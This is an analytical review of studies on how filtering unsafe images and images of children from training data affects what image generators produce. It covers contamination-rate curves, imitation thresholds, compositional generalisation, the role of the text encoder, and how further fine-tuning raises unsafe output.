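Creţu and colleagues trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on each dataset, so their results can't show how much a somewhat better or worse filter would have changed Q, or whether Q depends on the number of images the filter missed or on their share of the data. Friedrich and colleagues varied both the number and the share, though for unsafe images in general rather than images of children. Their experiment is the most careful test so far of how an image generator's training data affects its output.

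### Seven training sets

The seven models had the same design, with 1.2 billion parameters and the same text encoder. They started from the same random seed and trained for the same number of steps, so only the training images differed. The researchers began with their full set of 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard, their main classifier, had flagged 1.2% of these as unsafe, and this share is the contamination rate.

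The 0% set excluded the flagged images. The 5% and 9.6% sets contained every image plus extra copies of the unsafe ones, so that each unsafe image appeared about four times on average in the 5% set and nine times in the 9.6% set. The other three sets were smaller. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from adversarial prompts, and LlavaGuard labelled the results.

In the table, unsafe output covers all the prompts, while Q covers only the adversarial ones.

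| Training images | Unsafe images | Contamination rate | Unsafe output | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% | 15 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% | 12 |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% | 10 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% | 9 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% | 12 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 10 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 9 |

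Among the four large sets, every increase in contamination raised the unsafe output. The absolute rates differed under the other three classifiers, but each rate was still lowest at 0% contamination and higher at 1.2% and 5%. With two other text encoders, increasing contamination from 0% to 1.2% raised the rate by 3.8 and 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the original encoder. A model with three times as many parameters had an unsafe output rate of 16.3% at 0% contamination and 19.7% at 1.2%, almost the same as the smaller model. The researchers didn't train the larger model at higher contamination rates, so they don't know whether its unsafe output would level off at the same point.

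The composition of the training data has a small effect on the number of queries an adversary needs. Removing every flagged image from the most contaminated set raises Q from 9 to 15, which adds half a minute at five seconds an image. The choice of classifier matters more. For the 0% model, the four classifiers' rates across all prompts range from 9.2% to 19.3%, which correspond to Q values of 32 and 14.

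These values of Q describe an adversary who draws prompts at random from the test and accepts any kind of unsafe image. They also don't show the wide variation between prompts, which the researchers measured only on a 0% model. We therefore can't tell whether contamination makes more prompts work or makes the same prompts work more often. If it mainly adds new working prompts, an adversary who reuses good prompts would find the first unsafe image sooner but get little help with later ones.

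Training the same model again also changes the result. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the 0% set and five on the 1.2% set, and generated images from each with five sets of random noise. The models trained at 1.2% were very consistent, with average unsafe rates between 21.6% and 22.0%. The ones trained at 0% ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. If we treat each training run as one observation, the gap between the two sets is about 4 points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 6. So the effect is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. (The published table of these results has the same five figures in its first row and its first column, for both training sets. That looks like a copying error, so the true spread may be somewhat different.)

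### A curve that levels off

Going from 0% to 1.2% added 4 points of unsafe output. Going from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. Friedrich and colleagues summarised this pattern with a formula that pharmacologists use for the effect of a drug at different doses:

q(p) = q₀ + Δ × pⁿ / (Eⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the contamination rate and q is the share of output that is unsafe. In the fitted curve, q starts at q₀ = 16.6% with no contamination, and contamination can add at most Δ = 10.6 points. Half of that increase has appeared at a contamination rate of E = 1.2%, and n = 1.16 controls how sharply the curve bends. The curve therefore never rises above about 27% at any contamination rate.

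It explains 94% of the variation between the seven models, compared with 70% for a straight line. But it has four adjustable constants fitted to only seven points, which cover only four contamination rates.

The value of E is the least certain. Friedrich and colleagues note that it equals the contamination rate of their original data, and infer that contamination in uncurated web data already has half of its full effect. But their images came from other image generators, not from the web. Three of the seven points also lie at 1.2%, and one of these, from the model trained on only 100,000 images, has an unusually high rate. Fitting the same form of curve to only the four large sets gives an E of about 1.6%.

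The seventh model provides a partial check on the curve. The researchers trained it after fitting the curve to the other six, and the curve predicted its rate to within about 0.1 points. This match is limited evidence for the curve's shape, because one of the six earlier models already had the same contamination rate, 9.6%. It is a good test of whether the curve holds for a smaller training set, since the seventh model's was about a ninth of the size of that earlier model's.

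Suppose 9.6% of a collection is unsafe and a filter catches 90% of the unsafe images. About 1% of what remains is unsafe, and by the fitted curve the unsafe output falls from 26% to about 21.5%. The developer has removed nine-tenths of the unsafe images but achieved only half of the possible reduction in unsafe output. Achieving the rest would require removing the last tenth, which are the images that are hardest to detect.

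Friedrich and colleagues also describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe training data to 20.6% unsafe output as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because most of the prompts asked for unsafe content, and the model trained on no unsafe data still produced 16.6% unsafe output. The contamination accounts for the other 4 percentage points.

### Share or number?

Adding unsafe images to a collection normally raises both their number and their share. The smaller training sets separate the two.

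One comparison kept the contamination rate at 1.2% and reduced the training set from 8 million images to 1 million and then to 100,000. The number of unsafe images fell from 96,000 to 12,100 and then to 1,200, but unsafe output rose slightly, from 20.6% to 21.5% and then to 23.5%. This suggests that the number of unsafe images is not the main factor. The first increase is within the range expected by chance, but the second is not.

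The other comparison keeps the number of unsafe images at 96,000. In a training set of 8 million images, they make up 1.2% of the data, and 20.6% of the output is unsafe. In a set of 1 million, the same images make up 9.6%, and 26.2% of the output is unsafe. Adding about 7 million safe images to the smaller set therefore lowered the share of unsafe output without removing any images.

The way these models learn offers an explanation. Training reduces the average error over the whole set, and that average can be split in two:

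average error = (1 − p) × error on safe images + p × error on unsafe images

The share p of unsafe images in the training set determines how much they count in training, regardless of the set's size. Two sets with the same p move the model's parameters in much the same direction, provided that both are large enough to represent their subjects well. Friedrich and colleagues put the minimum at about a million images. The model trained on their smallest set, which falls below this minimum, also produced much less varied images.

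However, "number" can mean either how many different unsafe images the set contains or how many times in total the model trains on an unsafe image. Every model processed 25.6 million images in total, going over its set repeatedly. At 1.2% contamination, about 310,000 of those were unsafe, whatever the size of the set. Each unsafe image came up about 3 times in the largest of these sets, 26 times in the middle one and 256 times in the smallest. At 9.6% contamination, about 2.5 million of the images processed were unsafe. So the experiment shows that the number of different unsafe images hardly matters in this range, but a higher share of unsafe images always meant more training on them too.

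To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of the amount of training on them, the researchers trained another model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long. This doubled the amount of training on unsafe images without changing their share, and the unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share to 1.2%, with the usual length of training, raised the rate from 18.4% to 20.0%.

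This supports the conclusion about share, though not very firmly. The rates come from 4,000 prompts per model, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 18.4% and 20.0% about one time in sixteen. There was only one such model, and no 0% model was trained for twice as long to compare it with. That comparison matters because unsafe rates fell during most of the training. The 0% model's rate fell from 33.5% a quarter of the way through to 15.6% at the end. If longer training was still lowering the rate slightly, it could have hidden a small increase from the extra unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues therefore limit their claim to models with a fixed training budget.

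### Some categories respond more than others

LlavaGuard sorts unsafe images into nine categories. The table shows the five that make up most of the unsafe training images and the rarest category, self-harm.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
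| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Weapons and drugs are the largest category in the training data but account for only 0.8 of the 9.8 points that contamination added. Nudity and violence account for more than 2 points each. A developer who removes whatever is most common may therefore gain little, and Friedrich and colleagues recommend choosing what to filter by category.

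The researchers suggest that examples matter most when a category depends on knowing what something looks like, as nudity does. Whether a picture is hateful depends more on context, which a model may be able to get from the text encoder. That is plausible, but the figures for the rare categories are hard to interpret. The researchers drew their extra copies equally from all nine categories. Self-harm started with only about 200 images, so the 9.6% set must have contained each of them around 400 times. Self-harm output still rose by only 0.4 percentage points, but that was enough to more than double it. Hate output also more than doubled, while nudity output didn't quite double. The researchers' conclusion that hate and self-harm barely respond therefore holds for percentage points but not for ratios.

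The nudity figures are similar to those from tests of Stable Diffusion. Removing all the flagged images from the original 8 million cut nudity from 4.5% of output to 2.7%, a drop of 40%. Gandikota and colleagues found that nudity fell by nearly half between versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, after Stability AI filtered the training data. The two tests used different prompts and detectors, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But neither result suggests that filtering out explicit images comes close to removing a model's ability to draw nudity.

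Nudity also levels off early. Most of its increase had already appeared at 1.2% contamination, whereas violence was still rising at 9.6%. The overall curve averages quite different curves, so a developer interested in one subject shouldn't use it to set a target.

Filtering seems to reduce the generation of children more than the generation of unsafe content. In the Creţu study, filtering cut the share of child images in CC3M by a factor of 12, and the success rate for generating children fell by about two-thirds or more. In the Friedrich experiment, the share of unsafe training images differed by a factor of 16 between two models (9.6% and 0.6%), but their unsafe output differed by just over a quarter. The measures differ, since the Creţu study used human raters and a single subject, while the Friedrich experiment used a classifier and nine categories. But filtering also had less to remove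 in the Friedrich experiment, because most of the unsafe output would have appeared even with no unsafe training images.

### The case for absolute numbers

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Many Images Does It Take?* that a model needs between 200 and 700 training images of a person or an artist's work before it can produce a recognisable likeness. They call this number the imitation threshold.

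The direct way to find it would be to train many models, each with a different number of images of the same person. This would cost millions of dollars, so Verma and colleagues used models that already existed and compared different people instead. They worked with four groups of 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they took these steps:

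1. They searched the training captions for the name and used an image classifier to check whether the person or style really appeared. On average it did in only 60% of the images.
2. They generated 1,000 images of that person, or in that style, with five prompts and 200 seeds per prompt.
3. They used a program that compares faces or styles to score how closely the generated images resembled the real ones.

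Finally, the researchers ordered the names by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the first jump in the scores. Below this threshold for celebrities, the generated faces had almost nothing in common with the real ones.

The method assumes that people within a group are interchangeable, so the model's drawings of someone with 100 training images show how well it would have drawn someone else in the group if it had trained on 100 images of them. It also assumes that every image of a person is equally useful.

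The results cover three training collections of very different sizes.

| Training collection | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million images | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| 2.3 billion images (Stable Diffusion 1.1) | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| 5.85 billion images (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

For all four groups, the threshold is slightly lower in the largest collection than in the smallest, although the largest is nearly 15 times the size. One estimate is 626 images in the collection of 400 million and 617 in the collection of 5.85 billion. If a person's share of the data determined whether a model could draw them, the second figure would be about 9,200. On this evidence, diluting a few hundred pictures of someone with billions of other images does not stop a model from learning that person's face.

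Verma and colleagues didn't set out to compare the effect of the share of training images that show a person with the effect of their number, and their models differ in more than the size of the data. They attribute the difference between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 to the text encoders. They also counted images in the full collections, while developers trained Stable Diffusion mainly on subsets, so the models may have trained on fewer images of each person than they counted. These problems could easily shift a threshold by a factor of two, but seem less likely to hide a factor of 15.

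People's judgements mostly agreed with the thresholds. Fifteen participants rated images of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether the likeness was recognisable matched the predictions 82.5% of the time. For art styles, one expert agreed with the predictions on 19 of 20. The researchers also trained an existing model further on people who were not in its original training data. It needed about 250 images to imitate them, close to an estimate of 234.

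That estimate of 234 seems to come from an earlier version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), which gives it as the threshold for politicians in Stable Diffusion 1. The later version gives 284 for Stable Diffusion 1.1. For classical artists, the estimate for the same model went from 112 to 304. These thresholds are only rough guides, since revising the method nearly tripled one of them. Using a different random sample of names also moved the celebrity threshold by about 85 images in either direction.

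A threshold for faces doesn't carry over to other subjects. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion struggles to draw a beaker, even though the word appears in about 52,000 of its training captions. The phrase "walking left" appears in 431 captions, and the model draws it correctly only occasionally. Some images also contribute much more than others to what the model learns. Verma and colleagues found one celebrity whom the model couldn't draw despite 706 training images, probably because only 6 of them showed her alone.

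A controlled experiment with simple shapes also suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-made pictures of coloured spheres and cubes. They varied the size of the training set from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures and, separately, how evenly it covered the possibilities. In an uneven set, for example, pictures with two spheres were far more common than pictures with nine.

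For colours and positions in simple scenes, the size and unevenness of the training set didn't make much difference, and the models were right over 90% of the time. For counting, size mattered a great deal. With 2,000 pictures, the models memorised them and scored almost perfectly. At 10,000 and 50,000, they could no longer memorise everything and hadn't yet learned to count, so their accuracy dropped sharply. It recovered at 100,000. This pattern was largely the same regardless of how uneven the set was.

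Jeong and colleagues measured whether a model could draw what the prompt asked for, which is closer to what an adversary cares about than the average rate across a mixed test. However, their largest training set was only as big as the smallest one in the Friedrich experiment, whose result did not fit the pattern. Both studies suggest that models trained on so few images behave unusually, and they give no reason to expect the same at the scale of a commercial model.

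### What the two child-filtering datasets can't settle

Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower Q on LAION-Face to its size, and so expect filtering to do even worse on commercial datasets.

But the filtered LAION-Face data also had a larger share of child images.

| After filtering | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 1.65 million | 25.2 million |
| Images of children | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
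| Share showing children | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Q, heuristic prompting | 12 | 9 |

LAION-Face had 53 times as many child images left as CC3M, and their share of the dataset was 3.5 times as large. Even the low end of the estimate for LAION-Face, 1.4%, is more than twice the share in CC3M. Q should therefore be lower on LAION-Face whether only the number matters or only the share does.

A third possible cause, apart from chance differences between training runs, is the share of training images that contain faces. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, while more than half of those in CC3M contain no people. A model that trains mostly on faces should get better at drawing them, including the faces of children. Creţu and colleagues mention both this and the size of the dataset when they explain why the unfiltered LAION-Face model drew children better.

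To extend the result to commercial models, we need to know whether it depends on the number of child images left after filtering or on their share of the dataset. In a collection of two billion images with the same original share of children as CC3M, the same detector would leave nearly 900 times as many child images, but their share would still be about 0.6%. If the result depends on the number, a model trained on that collection should produce children much more readily than the CC3M model did, as Creţu and colleagues expect. If it depends on the share, the two models should produce children about equally readily, with a Q somewhere near 12. Neither explanation implies that the same filter would work better on a larger dataset, so their pessimism about commercial models doesn't depend on which is right. However, their claim that the problem gets worse with scale requires the number to matter.

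### Can both be right?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Verma and colleagues tested whether a model can produce a particular face at all, while Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model produces something from a set of broad categories. The number of training images of a subject could determine whether a model learns it, and their share of the training data could then influence how often the subject appears.

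The threshold for learning a celebrity's face is between about 0.1 and 1.6 images per million, while the lowest nonzero contamination rate that Friedrich and colleagues tested is 6,000 per million. Their smallest contaminated set had 1,200 unsafe images, including more than 300 of nudity. If a few hundred images are enough to learn what something looks like, most of the common categories were above the threshold in every contaminated set, and adding more examples would have made little difference.

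A celebrity's name is an unusually precise label. A prompt containing one draws on a few hundred training images and almost nothing else, so the rest of the training data matters little. A prompt for a broad category draws on many kinds of images, both safe and unsafe, and their proportions are more likely to matter. The word "child" seems closer to a broad category, but nobody has tested whether it behaves like one.

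This reconciliation is a guess that fits the results. If it is right, a developer filtering out a broad category could aim for a low share of those images in the training data, and adding clean images would help somewhat. For a named person, or anything else with its own distinctive word, only the count would matter, and the filter would have to leave fewer than a few hundred images no matter how large the collection is.

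By that standard, the child filter left far too many images of children in both datasets. CC3M still had at least 14 times the highest estimate of the threshold, and LAION-Face had more than 700 times. The comparison is loose because "child" is a category rather than a single face. A model might need more images to learn a category, or fewer, since it can learn much of what it needs from pictures of adults.

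Training a new model on a random fifteenth of the filtered LAION-Face data, for the same number of steps, would help explain the gap between CC3M and LAION-Face. The subset would be about as large as the filtered CC3M. It would have the same kind of pictures as the full LAION-Face set and the same 2.1% share of children, but only about 34,000 child images instead of 519,000. If Q stayed at 9, the number of images could not explain the difference between the datasets. If Q rose to 12 or more, the size of the dataset would be the likely cause. Each model would take roughly 480 processor-hours, so a university group could train several, which it would need to do to rule out chance differences between runs as the explanation.

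Settling whether the number or the share of images of a subject matters in general would take a larger experiment on a harmless subject that is easy to label, such as bicycles. Researchers would build training sets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million images, with versions of each containing 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bicycle images. They would train several models on each version and measure Q with human judges. If the number matters, models trained on 1,000 bicycle images should have a similar Q whatever the size of the set. If the share matters, 1,000 bicycle images in 1 million should give the same Q as 100,000 in 100 million. The Friedrich experiment couldn't fully separate the share of unsafe images from the amount of training on them, so researchers would have to run everything twice, once with the same total amount of training for every model and once with the same number of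 passes over each image.

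## Can a model produce content that was completely removed from its training data?

At a contamination rate of 0%, the training data contains no unsafe images, so it doesn't matter whether their number or their share drives the effect. The 0% model that Friedrich and colleagues trained still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time on a test made up mostly of adversarial prompts, more than half the 26.4% rate of the most contaminated model.

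Friedrich and colleagues favour the explanation that the model composed unsafe images from parts it had learned from safe ones. They reached this explanation mainly by testing the alternatives: the filter may have missed some unsafe images, the text encoder may have supplied what the training images lacked, or the classifier may have mislabelled harmless output.

### Stricter filters and real photographs

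In the main experiment, "0%" meant only that LlavaGuard had flagged none of the remaining training images. Other classifiers did flag some of them. LlamaGuard-3 rated about 12.5% of these images unsafe, but only 9.2% of the images the trained model generated, even though most of the prompts asked for unsafe content.

The researchers therefore built a stricter set by discarding every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, which removed another 14.7% of the clean images. They trained a model on it from scratch, along with several others for comparison. For every model in the table, the training set excluded all images that the stated filter had flagged.

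| Filter | Training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard only (the original 0% model) | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| All four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard only, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| All four classifiers, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| LlavaGuard only, real photographs | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

The stricter filter lowered the floor by 3 percentage points, or by 1.5 points when the two training sets were the same size. Each figure comes from a single training run. Retraining on the original 0% set had shifted the rate by almost 5 points, so chance could explain much of the drop, but not the remaining rate of 13.6%.

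Missed images could easily account for the 3 points of unsafe output that the stricter filter removed. Friedrich and colleagues argue that these images were too rare to matter, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original clean set. But in their main experiment, a contamination rate of 1.2% added 4 points of unsafe output. Missed images are a poor explanation for the remaining 13.6%, because they would have to be common and also get past all four classifiers, including one that flagged about an eighth of the collection.

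A better reason to doubt that missed images explain the floor is that LlavaGuard screened both the training images and the model's output. It had passed every training image, so if the model had only imitated those images, LlavaGuard should have passed nearly all of the output too. The flagged images must therefore differ from the training images in some way that LlavaGuard could detect.

The difference may be small, though. Pictures vary continuously, and a classifier filters out those above some threshold. A model trained on many pictures just below the threshold will sometimes produce one just above it. The four-classifier filter probably removed many of these borderline pictures, but nobody knows how many it left.

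The floor might also have been a quirk of generated images, since all the images in the main experiment came from other image generators. Training on real photographs from the web raised it to 23.1%, which is higher than the score of any earlier 0% model and higher than the 20.6% of the model trained on generated images with 1.2% contamination. In this comparison, the choice of safe images affected the score more than removing the unsafe ones did.

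Friedrich and colleagues don't say why photographs raised the floor. The two sets differed in subjects, captions and realism, so any of these could be the cause. The researchers filtered the photographs with LlavaGuard alone and didn't train a model on just those that passed all four classifiers.

### The text encoder's part

The text encoder had been trained on other data, which was not filtered for this experiment. To see how much the encoder contributed, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the 0% model with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to unlearn unsafe content.

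| Classifier judging the output | Default encoder | CLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.3% | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 9.2% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 9.2% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

SafeCLIP's safety training lowered the floor by about a third compared with ordinary CLIP, from 14.7% to 9.6%, and all four classifiers showed a clear drop. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise a 42% reduction compared with the default encoder, but ordinary CLIP is the fairer comparison because it has the same design as SafeCLIP.

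Changing the encoder lowered the model's rate more than filtering the data did. The rate was 13.0% with SafeCLIP and unfiltered images, compared with 16.6% with the default encoder and filtered images. Developers have to choose the encoder early, because they can't easily swap a frozen encoder once the main training has begun.

A lower rate doesn't show that the denoising network has lost any ability. SafeCLIP may just give the network a vaguer embedding of an unsafe prompt, and the network may still be able to draw the content missing from that embedding.

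Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the default encoder was passing on a single "unsafe" signal. Mathematically, the encoder's numbers for each prompt are a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the unsafe direction, v. Before each prompt's representation e reached the denoising network, they subtracted the part of it that lay along v:

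e′ = e − (e·v / v·v) v

If the unsafe direction in the encoder's output carried the signal that produced unsafe images, removing it should have lowered the unsafe rate. On the 256 prompts run 16 times each, the unsafe rate was 15.6% with the encoder's output unchanged, 16.8% with the unsafe direction removed, and 15.4% with a random direction removed. The 95% ranges are about ±1.1 percentage points, so removing the unsafe direction had no detectable effect.

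This rules out only the simplest version of the idea. An encoder can spread the same information over many directions, or represent it in a way that this kind of subtraction would not remove. The SafeCLIP result shows that the encoder matters in some way.

### How strong is the case for composition?

With missed images and a simple encoder signal mostly ruled out, Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the floor points to the denoising network's capacity to combine safe parts into unsafe wholes. This is plausible because violence makes up the largest part of the floor, 5.0 of the 16.6 points, and a violent scene can consist entirely of people, objects and colours that also appear in harmless pictures.

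But none of their tests measured composition directly. To do that, the researchers would need to choose a particular combination, confirm that no training image shows it, and check whether the model can produce it. An appendix to the paper still labels the 16.6% a "text encoder baseline". The researchers added several of their tests after the original experiments, so the label may be left over from an earlier interpretation.

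Errors by the classifier, LlavaGuard, could also account for part of the floor. A quarter of the way through training, the 0% model's rate was still 33.5%, and the rate for the model with 1.2% contamination was 33.7%. A second pair of training runs gave 28.8% and 28.7%. The unsafe training images had made no difference at that stage, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging something else, perhaps badly drawn bodies. When the researchers trained another model for too long on a small set of pictures, its images broke down into artefacts that also set off the classifier.

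Bad drawing can't be the whole explanation, because the finished 0% model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time with ordinary prompts. Something in the adversarial prompts would also have to contribute. Having people check a few hundred of the flagged images would show how many were really unsafe.

The floor also varies widely by subject. In a sample taken near the end of training, with about 400 prompts from each category, the 0% model produced an unsafe image for about 39% of the nudity prompts and 32% of the violence prompts, but only 5% of the animal cruelty prompts. The nudity rate gives a Q of about 7, even though LlavaGuard had flagged none of the training images. For a developer who cares about one subject, the overall floor could be much too high or too low.

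Composition probably explains a good part of the 16.6% floor, but we can't tell how much. Borderline training images and classifier errors could also be adding to it, so we shouldn't read it as the rate at which the model generates unsafe content that was absent from its training data.

### A character the model had never seen

Creţu and colleagues ran a much smaller test and got the opposite result. To be certain that the concept was absent from the model's training data, they chose one that didn't exist when the model was trained. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that came out in November 2022.

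This is a purer case of complete removal than the Friedrich experiment, because no detector could have missed anything and the character was also absent from the text encoder's training data. The researchers tried the character's name and 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, five times each. None of the images showed the character. About 100 failures show only that Q is at least about 100, but every child-filtered model in their main study needed far fewer queries.

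The obvious explanation is that Sprigatito was a new object, while the unsafe images were new combinations of familiar things. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) distinguishes recombining known parts, the usual subject of research on composition, from learning a new part. It adds that large models may already have learned so many parts that most new things are closer to unseen combinations than to unseen concepts.

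That reasoning doesn't fully apply to Sprigatito, a small green cartoon cat. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had surely learned about cats, cartoons and the colour green, so a detailed enough description should produce something similar. But the character has one exact design, so any other green cat counts as a failure.

The two experiments also differ in how much the judge would accept. Friedrich and colleagues counted any image that fell into any of nine broad categories, while Creţu and colleagues accepted only a single design. Composition works well for producing some member of a broad category but poorly for producing a specific design the model has never been shown. A filter should therefore work best for things with a distinctive appearance that can't be guessed from their parts, such as a particular character or a private person's face. It should work worst for subjects like violence, which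 many different arrangements of ordinary things can depict.

Children fall somewhere between the two, because adults share most of a child's features but a child isn't just a small adult. OpenAI's filtered GLIDE model, which never produced a recognisable person, had much less related material to learn from because its training set contained few people of any age.

### How models learn to combine parts

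To test composition directly, researchers need to know every combination in the training data, so they mostly use simple shapes. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana et al., 2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set included only four of the eight possible combinations: a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one property.

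The models eventually drew all eight combinations. They first learned those in the training set, then, at around the 20th pass through the data, those that differed from a training example in one property. They learned the last combination, which differed in two properties, suddenly at around the 40th pass. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses the same distinction and treats combinations that differ in two properties as the more informative test. Nobody has measured how many properties separated the unsafe images in the Friedrich experiment from the nearest training image.

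Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden jump by multiplication. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and shape are all right, so

success rate = rate for size × rate for colour × rate for shape.

If each of the three properties succeeds 90% of the time, the combination succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one property's success rate is still 10%, the combination's can't be higher than 10%, however good the others are. The researchers scored pictures by multiplying in this way, so the rule is partly built into their measurements, but it also holds if the three properties succeed or fail independently.

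By the same rule, if a model draws a subject correctly 90% of the time and an added feature 80% of the time, it draws the combination correctly 72% of the time, and Q is 3. A filter that reduces the subject's rate to 27% reduces the combination's rate to about 22% and raises Q to 13. The combination becomes impossible only if the filter reduces the rate for one of the parts to zero.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether parts really are independent by asking models for one property outside the range in their training data and checking whether they still got the others right. They usually did. When a model that had learned size, position, shape and colour was asked for an unfamiliar size, it got the other three right every time. Position was the exception, as an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on shape from 100%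 to 32%.

In their main experiments, models were much better at combining familiar attributes in new ways than at producing new values of an attribute. A model trained on about a third of the possible pairings of colours and shapes got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour right 94% of the time on pairings it had never seen. With three-quarters of the pairings in training, it was always right. But a model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw them reliably only up to about 24 pixels, and failed from 27. Increasing the number of training images from 10,000 to 80,000 didn't extend the range.

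Apparent age is also a continuous property, and a filter for children removes one end of its range. If age behaves like size, a model trained only on adults might draw people who look a little under 18 but not small children. This could partly explain why people in the filtered models' successful images looked about 15 on average, although the images the detector missed are probably a bigger reason.

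Sethi and colleagues also found that the variety of training images mattered more than their number. When each shape had appeared in about two colours, the models drew unseen pairings correctly about 40% of the time. When each shape had appeared in six or more, the models were always right. Extra pictures of the same pairings brought no consistent benefit. If this holds for photographs, a few hundred images that the filter missed and that show a subject in many settings could help a model more than thousands that show it in one.

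The reverse also seems true. In another of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, only triangles had a certain property in the training data. When they asked for a circle with that property, the model drew a triangle.

These results come from simple pictures, and composition gets harder as scenes become more complicated. Jeong and colleagues withheld combinations from a ten-by-ten grid of values, and accuracy on the missing combinations fell as they withheld more. Larger training sets helped but did not stop the fall. Colours were easiest to combine with objects, harder with numbers of objects, and hardest with positions. When asked for two kinds of more realistic object that had never appeared together, the models often drew only one.

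So models can combine concepts, but they do it unevenly. Adding glasses to a face is probably more like changing a colour than arranging separate objects, which is another reason to think the proxy in the Creţu study was easy. Combinations that depend on an exact arrangement may be much harder to produce, whether or not the training data was filtered.

Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training examples of one combination from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colour after about 10 examples, but needed more to learn to change shape. They suggest that a filter needn't be perfect as long as it leaves fewer examples than this threshold, much like the imitation threshold for faces. They also warn that findings from such small models can't be applied directly to large ones. A threshold of 10 examples in a training set of 5,000 is weak evidence about the threshold in a collection of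 two billion.

### Further training on safe images

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further on a small, carefully chosen set of images to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with all their models, using images that all four classifiers labeled safe.

| Contamination rate in the main training | Unsafe output before | Unsafe output after | Increase in points |
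|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

Every model became less safe, and among these four the cleanest one changed most. After the extra training, it produced about as many unsafe images as the 5% model had before. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

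No classifier flagged anything in the extra images, so the models can't have learned unsafe content from them in any obvious way. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that greater capability and realism caused the increase, as they do for the rise among newer models. On this view, the 0% model could already produce much of this content, but drew it too poorly for the classifier to recognise. The higher floor for real photographs would also fit this explanation. Damaged images are a less likely cause, because a much shorter run of extra training raised the rate by the same 8.7 points.

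Using SafeCLIP, the safer text encoder, didn't prevent the increase. On a smaller set of prompts, the 0% model went from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with the default encoder. The percentages stayed lower with SafeCLIP but rose by about as much. This is further evidence that the extra training changed what the denoising network could draw, or how well it drew it.

A developer should therefore test a filter on the finished model. A test straight after the main training would have given the 0% model a Q of 17 across all the prompts, but users would have received a model with a Q of 11.

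The examples above arose by accident and involved harmless images. Deliberate further training can also restore a filtered concept. Creţu and colleagues found this with Sprigatito, and *Opt-In Art* (2024) found it with artistic styles in a model trained only on photographs. Filtering alone therefore does not secure open-weight models.

### Why filtering lasts longer in language models

The results for language models are more encouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text on biology topics that could be misused from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of the removed knowledge, and they did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

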